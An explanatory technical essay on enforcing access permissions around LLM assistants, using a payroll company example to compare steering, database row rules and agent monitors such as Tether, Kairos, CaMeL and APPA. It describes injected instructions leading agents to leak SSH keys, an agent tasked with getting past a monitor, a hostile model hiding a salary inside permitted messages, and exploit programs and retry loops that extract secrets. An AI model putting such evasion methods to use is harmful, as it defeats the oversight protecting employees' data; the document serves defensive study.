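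1. Before anyone uses the system, they run sample questions under each permission and average the activations at selected layers. The average for permission p is its anchor, cₚ.
2. When a question arrives, the system measures how far its activations h are from the anchor for the requester's permission.
3. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is large, the system refuses.
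4. If the distance is in between, the system adds a correction v to the activations:

v = α(cₚ − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h)

The sum covers every permission j that the requester lacks. The first term pulls the activations towards the authorised anchor, and the second pushes them away from the forbidden anchors. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. If activations were single numbers, with h at 3, the authorised anchor at 1 and one forbidden anchor at 5, v would be 0.6 × (−2) − 0.02 × 2 = −1.24, which would move the activations from 3 to 1.76, closer to the authorised anchor.

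In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learned the corrections from examples instead. They found that permissions affect activations mainly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions captured 80 per cent of the variation. PERMIT therefore changes only a small part of the activations, which helps the model keep giving useful answers to permitted questions.

They tested it on hospital records, where each role could read certain fields but the model received the whole passage. These are the shares of answers that disclosed restricted information:

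| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT, stronger version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When Sun and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to ignore its rules or pretend that the requester was an administrator, disclosures rose from 9 to 14 per cent when the rules were in the prompt, and from 0 to 1 per cent with PERMIT. They do not claim a formal guarantee for PERMIT, and recommend adding it to existing access controls rather than replacing them.

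In both methods, software outside the model supplies the permission and makes the correction. The model is still a trusted subject, because the restricted information is already in its weights or input, and its later layers determine whether the correction enforces the permission. A trigger could cause a backdoored model to disclose the information despite the correction.

### From error rates to attacks

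Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. If it receives 10,000 of them, it will leak about 100 times. If a requester tries n independent variants and each has probability p of getting through, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.01 and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Better models help, but an attacker can compensate by trying more often:

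| Forbidden requests refused | Expected leaks in 10,000 | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 100 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1% |

Real attempts are not independent. At one extreme, a model might always leak one record in 100 and never leak the rest, so further questions about a safe record would achieve nothing. The authorisation tests by Xu and colleagues suggest some clustering of this kind. The strongest existing model failed at least 2.18 per cent of single attacks but withstood 32 attacks in 81 per cent of cases. If its failures had been independent, it would have withstood them in at most about half.

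However, an attacker can also do better than the formula predicts, because he can use the responses to earlier variants to choose the next one. He may learn from a refusal which words to avoid, and from a partial answer what works. Once he finds a successful wording, he can try it on every other employee's record. He also searches for records that somebody wants, whereas in ordinary use, 100 leaks in 10,000 requests might be scattered among people who did not want the information.

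An ordinary test estimates the average error over the requests that its designers chose, whereas an attacker needs only one request that fails. The results from Zhang and colleagues for Llama 3 8B illustrate the difference:

| Method | Violation rate on ordinary questions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No access rules in the prompt | 2.5% | 90.3% |
| Access rules in the prompt | 2.1% | 27.8% |
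| Steering | 0.7% | 9.3% |

The violation rate is based on restricted terms in the answers, while the last column counts successful attempts to impersonate another role. On ordinary questions, the model with no access rules had a violation rate almost as low as the model with rules. Most of those questions evidently gave it little reason to disclose restricted information, so a low violation rate was weak evidence that a model would enforce a policy.

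Even these attacks came from a prepared set. Defences have generally proved weaker in evaluations where attackers adapt to them than in fixed tests.

Confirming a very low error rate also takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model wrongly allows fewer than one forbidden request in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures. The operator would have to repeat the tests after changing the model or the prompt.

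Organisations sometimes accept a security check that an attacker could pass by luck. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a thief with three guesses at a random PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. Banks can rely on this because they count the guesses and know the odds. The payroll company could limit attempts by suspending an employee's access after ten refused requests. At an error rate of 1 per cent, ten independent tries would have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 63 per cent for 100 tries.

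But the company does not know the error rate for the wording an attacker will choose. A limit on refused requests also does not stop a request that works the first time, perhaps because the attacker practised on his own copy of the model. Guessing one customer's PIN does not reveal anyone else's, but an attacker who finds wording that works can share it with a thousand colleagues, who can each use it once without reaching the limit.

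## What can a model do with only the requester's rights?

In the simplest untrusted design, the model never has more authority than the requester and keeps nothing from earlier sessions. A requester who manipulates the model through a prompt therefore gains no access he didn't already have. Enforcing the access policy then depends on the login service, the database and some checking code.

### One payroll question from login to answer

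Suppose Tom, a manager, asks the payroll assistant what Priya earns. The login service has already identified him, and the software around the model opens a database connection in his name. The model writes a query for Priya's salary. The query does not identify the requester, and nothing the model writes can change whose connection the query uses.

The database then adds the access rule to the query. Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong published this technique, query modification, in 1974. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) gives the example of a user named Smith, who may see only information about himself. When Smith asks for Jones's salary, the database adds the condition that the name must also be Smith, and no row meets both conditions. For the payroll company, the condition would be that the record belongs to Tom or to someone who reports to him. If Priya reports to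 Tom, his query returns her salary. If one of her colleagues makes the same request, the query returns no rows, so the model has no salary to disclose.

The rule has to cover columns too, because a manager may see salaries but not bank details. Stonebraker and Wong's algorithm collects every column that a query uses, including those in its conditions, and looks for rules that cover all of them. Suppose a clerk may read names but not salaries, and asks for the names of everyone who earns more than 64,000. The answer would show only names, but the query also uses the salary column, so her permission does not cover it. Checking the columns in conditions closes the kind of gap that the 1989 SQL standard left open for updates and deletions.

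Oracle's Virtual Private Database applies the same idea to individual rows. An administrator writes a policy function and attaches it to a table. Whenever someone queries the table, the server calls the function and adds the condition it returns to the query before running it. The function can use facts that the database looked up at login, such as the user's customer number. In Byun's example, the rule also applies to changes, so a user can add a row under his own name but not one that names someone else as the owner.

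Some questions need documents instead of rows. If Tom asks how a bonus would affect Priya's pension, the assistant searches the company's files and gives the model the passages that match best. Each passage needs a label that records who may read it, and the search should discard forbidden passages before it ranks the rest. Suppose it instead picks the ten best matches from all the files and then removes the ones closed to Tom. If eight of the ten come from a confidential redundancy plan, he gets only two passages, which suggests that closed files contain material relevant to his question. He also misses eight passages he could have read, because they ranked too low. Filtering first avoids both problems and is the order that Denning's condition for databases requires.

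The permission labels in the search index must also match the files' current permissions. If the personnel department restricts a file at noon and the index copies permissions only at midnight, the assistant can quote the file for twelve hours to people who no longer have access.

Changes need a check outside the model as well. If Tom asks the assistant to approve Priya's leave, the model proposes the action, and ordinary code checks whether Tom may approve it. The code must take Tom's identity from his session, not from the model's proposal, because a hostile model could name the payroll director as the requester.

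### One account for everyone

Developers often take a shortcut and give the assistant a single service account that can read everything. They then manage only one credential, and the software can share connections between requesters. But row rules then can't limit what each requester reads, because every query runs as the same database user. Byun's sample policy function returns no condition when the user is the administrator, and otherwise limits the query to rows the user owns. If an assistant logs in as the administrator, every requester can read every row.

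Long before language models, application developers took the shortcut of enforcing access rules in their own code. Suciu (2004), in *Current Research Topics in Data Security*, explained that they did this for rules about individual rows because SQL's permissions were too coarse. They then needed checks at every user interface, and it was easy to get one wrong. Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, also saw many drawbacks in leaving such rules to application code.

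A shared account can still be safe if trusted code sets the requester's identity in the database before each query and the model cannot change that setting. Oracle lets an administrator allow only one named package of code to change the setting, and that package reads the identity from the login session. On a system where an ordinary SQL command can change the identity, a model that is allowed to run any SQL can act as any user.

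Without such a setting, the shared account makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the finance director's salary can get the assistant to read it for him. If the assistant has only the employee's rights, it can't read the salary either.

A third party can still use the requester's rights by planting instructions that the model follows. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent that follows such instructions a confused deputy, because it stays within the authority it received but violates the intent of its task. The paper cites a 2025 case, published by the security company HiddenLayer, in which text in a code repository led a coding assistant to send out private SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. In another case, calendar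 invitations steered assistants against their users' wishes. Several such attacks exploited no software flaw and used only permissions that the agents legitimately held, so a check on those permissions would not have detected them.

Two systems from late 2026, Tether and Kairos, therefore check more than the requester's permissions. Both hold back an agent's effects on the outside world until a monitor has examined them.

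### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name for agents that run commands on a computer. The text of a command may not reveal its effects. For example, a command that runs a Python script could open any file or contact any server. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the requests that programs make to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

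Tether also remembers where data has been. It keeps a label σ(r) for each file or server r, and a label T for everything the agent has taken into its working memory. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that respects both. These are three of its rules:

- When the agent reads r, T becomes T ⊔ σ(r).
- When the agent writes to r from memory, σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T.
- When a command copies file s to file d, d takes the label of s, combined with a label for the folder that holds d.

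Suppose an agent uploads a public status report to an outside site, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the salary file over the report. Tether allows this too, because nothing has left the computer, but it now labels the report as sensitive. When the agent repeats its first upload command, Tether refuses. Passing the salaries through several temporary files first would not help the agent, because the label follows each copy. A list of allowed commands would treat the two uploads alike, since their text is identical.

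The trusted computing base (TCB) includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer, the proxy and the code that infers actions from the trace. It also includes Lean, the programming language and proof checker in which Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy system. The model is outside the TCB. The adversary may know the whole policy and can make the agent run any command.

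Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that adding a permissive rule to a policy cannot undo an existing refusal, and that no other rule can bypass a policy marked as required. They also proved seven properties of the policy in their experiments, for sequences of actions of any length. Under that policy, for example, secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any, and secret data never leaves the local network.

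These proofs begin with the list of actions that Tether inferred, so they cannot show that the list is complete. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference in two ways. They generated chains of file operations, carried them out by randomly chosen methods and checked that Tether reached the right decision. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain, but each bypass revealed a specific bug that a programmer could fix permanently.

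For the main evaluation, they replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Among the runs whose actions it could model, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. They compared it with Auto Mode, the feature of Claude Code in which a model reviews commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
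| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

With the same policy in its instructions, the model raised fewer false alarms but missed about one attack in nine. It did not detect attacks inside scripts, because its input included only the command that started each script.

The false-alarm rate may be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running it repeatedly on the benchmarks. Even at 4.7 per cent, false alarms would outnumber real ones where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack. Some of the false alarms came from searches of the whole disk, which open secret files along with the rest, so Tether has to assume the agent read them.

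A recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal by trying another method, so the evaluation does not show how many tasks an agent would complete under Tether. Sistla and colleagues report that the tracing tool slowed their experiments and suggest faster replacements, but they give no figure for speed.

Tether can block connections to a database but cannot yet track which rows a query reads. The payroll company could use it for an agent that works on exported files. The company would still need the database's own row-level access rules for live queries.

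### Kairos

Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos for agents whose internals an operator cannot inspect or modify. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and all its effects on the working folder or the network pass through a monitor outside that machine. The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision.

Deferral helps because the first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work. In one example from Hempel and colleagues, an online guide contains an instruction for a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically each time someone records a new version of the code. Harmless guides also include this step, so refusing every hook would obstruct legitimate work. Kairos saves the hook in a temporary copy of the folder that only the agent can see, and lets the agent continue. When the agent records a version, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's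 private key. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt is good evidence that the hook should be removed too.

The monitor decides each effect as follows:

1. If a rule from the operator forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient's address or a command, came from a trusted source. The user's own instructions can count as one.
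3. It checks whether the destination may receive the data that the effect carries.
4. If both checks pass, it releases the effect. If either fails, it passes the decision to an "oracle", which can be a person or another language model.

Suppose a payroll officer asks the assistant to send a salary letter to an address she types. If the policy clears that recipient for salaries, Kairos releases the message. If the assistant instead found the address in an email, the oracle decides whether to release it. When the assistant needs a reply before it can continue, for example when it fetches a web page, the monitor cannot hold the request for later, so the oracle has to decide immediately.

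Kairos guarantees that every effect goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile and the oracle makes mistakes. They depend on the host computer, the virtual machine's isolation and the monitor. Hempel and colleagues also assume that a company supplying the model over the network does not collude with the attacker.

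Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects. It recognises sensitive values by comparing text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. A hostile model could encode a salary in a message to an address the user supplied. The monitor would not detect the salary and would release the message, even if the policy cleared that address only for public data. Hempel and colleagues exclude such deliberate disguises from their claims about authorisation. The operator therefore still trusts the model not to disguise the requester's data, although the model has no access to anyone else's.

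In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office tasks and 629 attacks that use planted text, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47 per cent to 2.7 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of tasks with Kairos and 82.7 per cent without it. In a stricter version, the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have passed to the oracle. Attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all the measured protection, and the oracle mainly allowed the agent to complete more tasks.

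Kairos reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Under attack, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 55.5 per cent of the tasks without Kairos and 37.1 per cent with it, because later steps often relied on effects that the monitor was still holding back. In a third benchmark, an attacker rewrote each planted text over six rounds to get past the defence and succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases.

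Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. The oracle's calls increased the number of tokens processed by 17.7 per cent in ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent under attack.

Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. They connected Kairos to the benchmarks through an adapter instead of the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools. The attack figures are therefore evidence about the policy and the oracle, but they provide little evidence about how well the isolation would hold.

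### Misusing rights that the requester does hold

Suppose a payroll officer tells the assistant to deal with the morning's emails. In one, an outsider posing as Priya asks for her salary to go to a new bank account. The officer is allowed to change bank details, so the database accepts the change from the assistant.

Kairos would probably defer this change, because the account number came from an untrusted email. But the oracle would then compare the change with the officer's instruction to act on her emails. The planted texts that still succeeded after six rounds of rewriting targeted tasks like this one, in which the user had delegated authority to a document. The oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

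Tether has a similar limit. If an agent may edit a file, Tether cannot distinguish a correct account number from a false one. Sistla and colleagues call inserting a false number a semantic attack, because it violates no rule about where data may flow. They estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other would require inspecting the content.

The payroll company can reduce the damage by treating the requester's rights as the maximum for each session. If the officer opens the assistant from her own holiday page, trusted code can start a session that may read only her holiday record, and text planted there could not use her power to change accounts. The company can also move its rule about written requests into the database. Priya would log in herself to confirm a new account number, and the database would reject any change without a matching confirmation,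 so neither the officer nor the model could redirect Priya's salary alone.

### Answers from filtered rows

Row rules can make a true figure misleading. Suppose the company's 1,000 employees earn 48,000 on average, and the people whose salaries Tom may see earn 61,000. He asks the model for the company's average salary. The database limits the query to the rows he may read and returns 61,000. Nothing in the result shows that rows are missing, so the model reports 61,000 as the company's average.

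Rizvi and colleagues addressed this problem for ordinary database users. In Byun's account of their work, a student who may see only her own grades asks for the average grade and receives her own average. If she asks which students scored above the average, the database returns nobody. Rizvi and colleagues called this approach the Truman model because it gives each user a restricted version of the database that looks complete.

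Their alternative, the non-Truman model, either runs a query unchanged or rejects it and tells the user. The operator first defines authorisation views, which are stored queries that describe what a user may see. The database accepts a query Q if somebody could have written an equivalent query Q′ using only those views. There are two versions of this test:

- Q is unconditionally valid if Q and Q′ give the same result whatever the database contains.
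- Q is conditionally valid if they give the same result in every possible state of the database that would look the same through the user's views.

A student's query for the average of her own grades is unconditionally valid, because she could calculate it from the view of her grades. Suppose students may also see the average for any course with more than ten people. Whether a query for the average in course 101 is valid then depends on how many people are in the course, so the query can pass only the conditional test. The database uses inference rules to look for a suitable Q′.

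Rejection suits a language model fairly well. If the database rejects Tom's query, the model can tell him that it cannot answer, or offer the average for his own team. A hostile model could still invent a company average, but an honest one would not mislead him by accident. But the database also rejects many queries for which a partial answer would be useful. The company could instead keep the silent filter and have conventional code display a notice beside each answer, saying that it covers only the records the requester may see. The notice should not give the number of hidden rows, which may be confidential.

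An operator might instead exempt averages from the row rules, since an average seems to reveal little about anyone. Stonebraker and Wong considered allowing averages over groups above a minimum size. Byun shows how to defeat the limit. Suppose 20 employees have names that come at or after Smith in the alphabet, and their average salary is 50,000. The average for the 19 who come after Smith is 49,000. Smith's salary is then

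20 × 50,000 − 19 × 49,000 = 69,000.

The database could exempt only averages over the whole table from the row rules. This would prevent the calculation, but a model that writes queries could then change the answer by accident. Tom's plain request for the average would return 48,000. If the model added a condition that looked harmless, such as leaving out blank names, the row rules would apply and the answer would be 61,000.

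### Flaws in the database's own rules

The deterministic part of the design can also be wrong. In *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control*, Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin used ordinary SQL features to carry out five attacks on six widely used database engines. Several of the attacks use a view, a stored query that people can read like a table, or a trigger, a command that the engine runs automatically when somebody changes a table.

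| Feature | What the attacker does | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger that runs with the rights of whoever sets it off | Attaches a deletion command to a shared table and waits for a more privileged user to add a row | The engine deletes data that he may not change |
| Permission on a view | Creates a view of a table that he may read but not share, and gives someone else access to it | The other person can read the table |
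| Withdrawn permission | Shares a view, then loses and regains the right to read the table beneath it | The old sharing takes effect again, though he may no longer share |
| Rule against duplicates | Adds a person's number to a table that he cannot read | An error message shows that the person was already there |
| Trigger that runs with its owner's rights | Changes a table that he may edit and watches how an administrator's trigger responds | He learns whether a value is in a hidden table |

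The first attack turns ordinary software into a confused deputy and doesn't involve a model. The fourth attack would work in the payroll company if a clerk could add names to a list of staff under investigation but not read it. SeaView avoided the same leak by accepting duplicate entries.

None of the six engines stopped the last two attacks, which reveal data. Results varied for the other three, which make unauthorised changes. Oracle stopped two and lacked the feature that the remaining one needed, while PostgreSQL stopped none. Guarnieri and colleagues tested versions that are now old, such as PostgreSQL 9.3.5 and Oracle 11g, so current versions may behave differently. They blamed the results on the lack of a precise definition of what SQL access control should achieve. They wrote one, along with a model of what an attacker can do, and built a mechanism that they proved secure against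 all five attacks.

Connecting a language model to the database can expose more of these flaws. A clerk who works through fixed forms can send only the commands that the forms produce, even if her account permits others. A model that writes its own SQL can use every command her account allows, and so can anyone who plants text that the model follows. All five attacks need commands that change data, permissions or the database's structure. The payroll company can therefore give the model a read-only connection and provide a short conventional procedure for each change that employees need to make, such as updating an address.

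## What if the model must read data the requester may not see?

A model with only the requester's rights cannot answer some reasonable questions. Suppose Anna asks the payroll assistant whether she earns less than colleagues who do comparable work. The answer depends on their salaries, but she may read only her own. If the model reads those salaries and writes the reply, it can leak them through its choice of facts and words, as the database engine behind an integrity lock can.

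Information-flow control lets the model read the salaries without relying on it to keep them secret. Software around the model tracks where the salaries go and blocks any flow that the policy forbids. The software would also block Anna's answer, so a trusted part of the system has to decide whether to release it.

### Combining labels

The software labels every input and gives each output the combined label of everything that could have affected it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues point out in *GIF* (2026) that any token a language model reads may influence any token it later writes. The cautious assumption is therefore that a reply depends on everything the model has read.

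In *APPA* (2026), Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues define a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is how far the system trusts its source. Two labels combine as follows:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Someone may read the result only if she may read every input, and the result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source.

Suppose Tom manages Anna and Priya, Mei manages Ravi, and Pat is a payroll officer. To answer Anna's question, the model reads five things in turn:

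| The model reads | Who may read it | Source | Session's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay policy | Everyone | Company | Everyone; company |
| Anna's salary | Anna, Tom, Pat | Company | Anna, Tom, Pat; company |
| Priya's salary | Priya, Tom, Pat | Company | Tom, Pat; company |
| Emailed pay survey | Everyone | Outside | Tom, Pat; outside |
| Ravi's salary | Ravi, Mei, Pat | Company | Pat; outside |

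The model may now reply only to Pat, and it may not take any action that requires a company source, such as changing a salary. If Anna asks about her own holiday balance in the same session, the software must withhold the model's reply too, because a hostile model could encode Ravi's salary in it.

Labels in a session can only become more restrictive, because neither operation can add a reader or raise the level of trust. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a label forbids a release, reading more data cannot make that release allowed.

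The APPA monitor works out the new label before each tool call. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email had gone. APPA first adds the label that the tool is expected to contribute, so it blocks the call before the tool reads anything. It checks again when the tool returns, in case the data differs from what the operator declared. The model is outside the trusted computing base (TCB), but the guarantee depends on correct labels and does not cover covert channels such as timing.

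### Separate model calls for separate data

An operator can slow this tightening by keeping data with different labels in different model calls. One example is the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads that data and returns values.

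CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and the quarantined model interprets text for that program (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. The payroll program could hold Anna's holiday balance in one variable and Ravi's salary in another, so the restrictions on his salary would not apply to her balance.

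FIDES, by Costa and colleagues (2025), keeps one label for everything its planning model has read. It can hide restricted values from the planning model and have a quarantined model answer questions about them, so that the planning model's label does not become more restrictive.

APPA separates data only when a task needs it. The agent can open a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. When the agent reads restricted data there, only the branch's label tightens. The branch can return an answer in a format chosen before the agent reads the data, such as yes or no, a number within fixed limits or an item from a closed list. It cannot return free text this way.

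None of these arrangements gives Anna her answer. The comparison depends on Priya's and Ravi's salaries, so it keeps their labels however many model calls it passes through. A restricted format does not change this because, as Kravchenko and colleagues note, even a choice from a closed list can carry information. Anna can get the answer only if the operator explicitly decides that more people may see it. Separate calls prevent the salaries from blocking unrelated answers, such as the one about her holiday.

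### Plans made before the model reads the data

An operator can also have the whole plan checked before any tool runs. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, do this in four stages:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a plan using imaginary apps, such as "load document" and "summarise text". It has no list of installed apps, so a malicious app's description cannot influence the plan.
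2. A second model matches each imaginary app to an installed one.
3. Ordinary code checks the plan against the labels. In one example, a plan loads financial data and passes it to an email app cleared only for personal data, so the check rejects it.
4. The system runs the approved plan, with each app in its own isolated environment.

The team tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which one app's output tries to make the agent call an attacker's app. ACE blocked every attack, and its best pair of models completed 75.2 per cent of users' tasks. The security score measured only whether an attacker's app ran, so it is evidence that outsiders could not redirect the plan, but not that ACE kept secrets. Users must also label every source, including their own requests, and the check will miss leaks of unlabelled data. ACE is not designed to prevent leaks through side channels.

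Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, writes its plans in a small language with six kinds of step. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so ordinary code can find every dependency in advance. A step that runs only when a condition holds also takes the condition's label. Suppose a plan shows Anna "yes" if Ravi earns more than she does and "no" otherwise. Both replies take the label of Ravi's salary, and SPA replaces them with a redaction mark. If a plan would send forbidden data to a tool, SPA rejects the whole plan.

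SPA also keeps labels on results that it stores for later sessions. A later planner sees a description of each result but not the result itself, and the data keeps its original label when a plan retrieves it. An assistant could therefore keep notes from a payroll officer's session without releasing them to the next employee.

ACE and SPA both treat the user's request as trusted. This assumption suits a personal assistant, whose user owns most of the data, better than it suits the payroll company, where the requester may be trying to get salary data they aren't allowed to see. The label checks would still apply to a plan written for a dishonest employee, but neither evaluation covered such users.

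### Leaks through a program's decisions

A program can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose it sends "See you Monday" if Priya earns more than 64,000 and "See you Tuesday" if she does not. Neither message contains her salary, but anyone who knows the rule can tell whether she earns more than 64,000.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that FIDES does not track secrets through such decisions. Its secrecy guarantee is explicit secrecy, which covers secret data that flows into an output but ignores how secret data affects which step runs next. Full noninterference is stronger. Like the guarantee for separate database engines, it requires that any two runs differing only in their secrets look the same to an observer who may not see those secrets. Because language models choose words partly at random, the requirement applies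 to the probability of each output. Explicit secrecy would allow a system to send the Monday and Tuesday messages, which noninterference would forbid.

FIDES also has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as true or false, because each can reveal only a little. Costa and colleagues did not enable it in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor who saw such a value pass could not tell an intended release from a leak.

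CaMeL does track decisions, but it labels a changed variable only if the program reaches the change. Garby and colleagues show how to exploit this with a program that, adapted to the payroll company, works as follows:

1. Set two variables, "high" and "low", to true.
2. If Priya earns more than 64,000, set "low" to false.
3. If "low" is true, set "high" to false.
4. If "high" is true, send an email to an outsider.

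If Priya earns more than 64,000, the second step changes "low" and labels it secret. The program then skips the third step, so "high" stays true without a secret label, and CaMeL allows the email. If she earns less, the third step sets "high" to false and the program sends nothing. The outsider can therefore tell whether she earns more than 64,000.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language called LLMbda to rule out such gaps. Every value in it carries a label, and every operation combines labels. They proved a form of noninterference for all LLMbda programs, including those that ask a model to write code and then run it. They checked the proof in Lean, and the proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model. The operator still has to label data correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. The proof also doesn't rule out an observer learning something from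 whether a run finishes.

### Leaks through refusals

A refusal can leak a secret if the system refuses only when the secret has a certain value. Suppose a program is written to email an outsider only if Priya earns more than 64,000, and the monitor blocks the email when the program tries to send it. A requester who learns that the monitor blocked the email then knows that Priya earns more than 64,000.

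One such signal reveals little, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. An attacker can therefore try again with a different threshold each time. If each attempt halves the remaining range, about 17 attempts will reveal an exact salary.

*Causality Laundering*, the 2026 paper that describes the ARM monitor, is about leaks through refusals. If a hostile model sees a refusal, it could use a later action that the monitor allows to pass on what it learned, even if the refusal itself is hidden from the requester.

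A safer monitor bases its refusals on labels rather than on the data. SPA checks a plan before any tool runs and applies the same restrictions to both branches of a condition, so its decision doesn't depend on what Priya earns. A tool error or a value in the wrong format can still end a run after SPA approves the plan, and such failures may depend on secret data.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, that does its retries on artificial data. It rewrites its program until the program works, and only then runs it on the real data. The errors that guide the rewriting therefore cannot reveal anyone's real salary.

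### The cost in completed tasks

These are the shares of tasks that agents completed. The CaMeL, Randori and SPA figures come from runs without attacks, whereas the APPA runs also tested resistance to attacks, and half of them encouraged the agent to follow instructions in the data:

| System | Tasks and model | Without flow checks | With flow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
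| Randori | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | Not reported | 75.0% |
| SPA | All of AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-nano | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| APPA | 20 company workflows, three models | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% |

The CaMeL figures come from tests by Garby and colleagues, who ran each of 16 banking tasks three times. With so small a sample, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without checks may be due to chance. Randori also used only some of CaMeL's policies, and its programs could endorse untrusted data when a task needed it. Without endorsement, Randori's score with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

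Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents.

SPA failed most of its tasks because its plans used outside data in actions that required a trusted source. Girrens and Wang report that its flow checks reduced successful attacks from four in 949 to none. The plan alone had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so in this test the checks added little protection and made the system much less useful. But AgentDojo's attacks mostly tested whether outsiders could redirect an agent, and an operator might need the same checks to keep salaries secret.

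APPA lost fewer tasks because it offers the agent permitted ways round a refusal, such as opening a branch or seeking approval for one specific action. With one model, removing these suggestions reduced the share of workflows completed from 88 to 35 per cent, and removing branches reduced it to 56.5 per cent.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA across the two benchmarks that Kravchenko and colleagues used. The runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 1,320 different tasks would be. In the company workflows, FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent of tasks and let 26 to 35 per cent of attacks succeed. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves, with policies that left out several of the rules the workflows tested, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well FIDES could perform.

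### Estimating which inputs mattered

Štorek and colleagues try to avoid over-tightening by measuring how much each input affected an output. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method, GIF, calculates how much small changes to the numbers for one passage would shift the probabilities of the model's next token. If the probabilities would barely shift, the passage contributes little information.

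GIF approximates the model near the current input as a noisy channel. If the change is a single number with variance τ, the output responds with strength a and the noise has variance 1, the channel carries

½ log₂(1 + τa²) bits.

With τ = 1 and a = 3, this is about 1.7 bits. If the output does not respond, a is 0 and the channel carries no information. GIF applies the same idea to many numbers at once.

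In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A monitor could block the recommendation because an outsider's text had the most influence on it. At the payroll company, a monitor could let Anna see her holiday balance if Ravi's salary had almost no measured effect on the reply.

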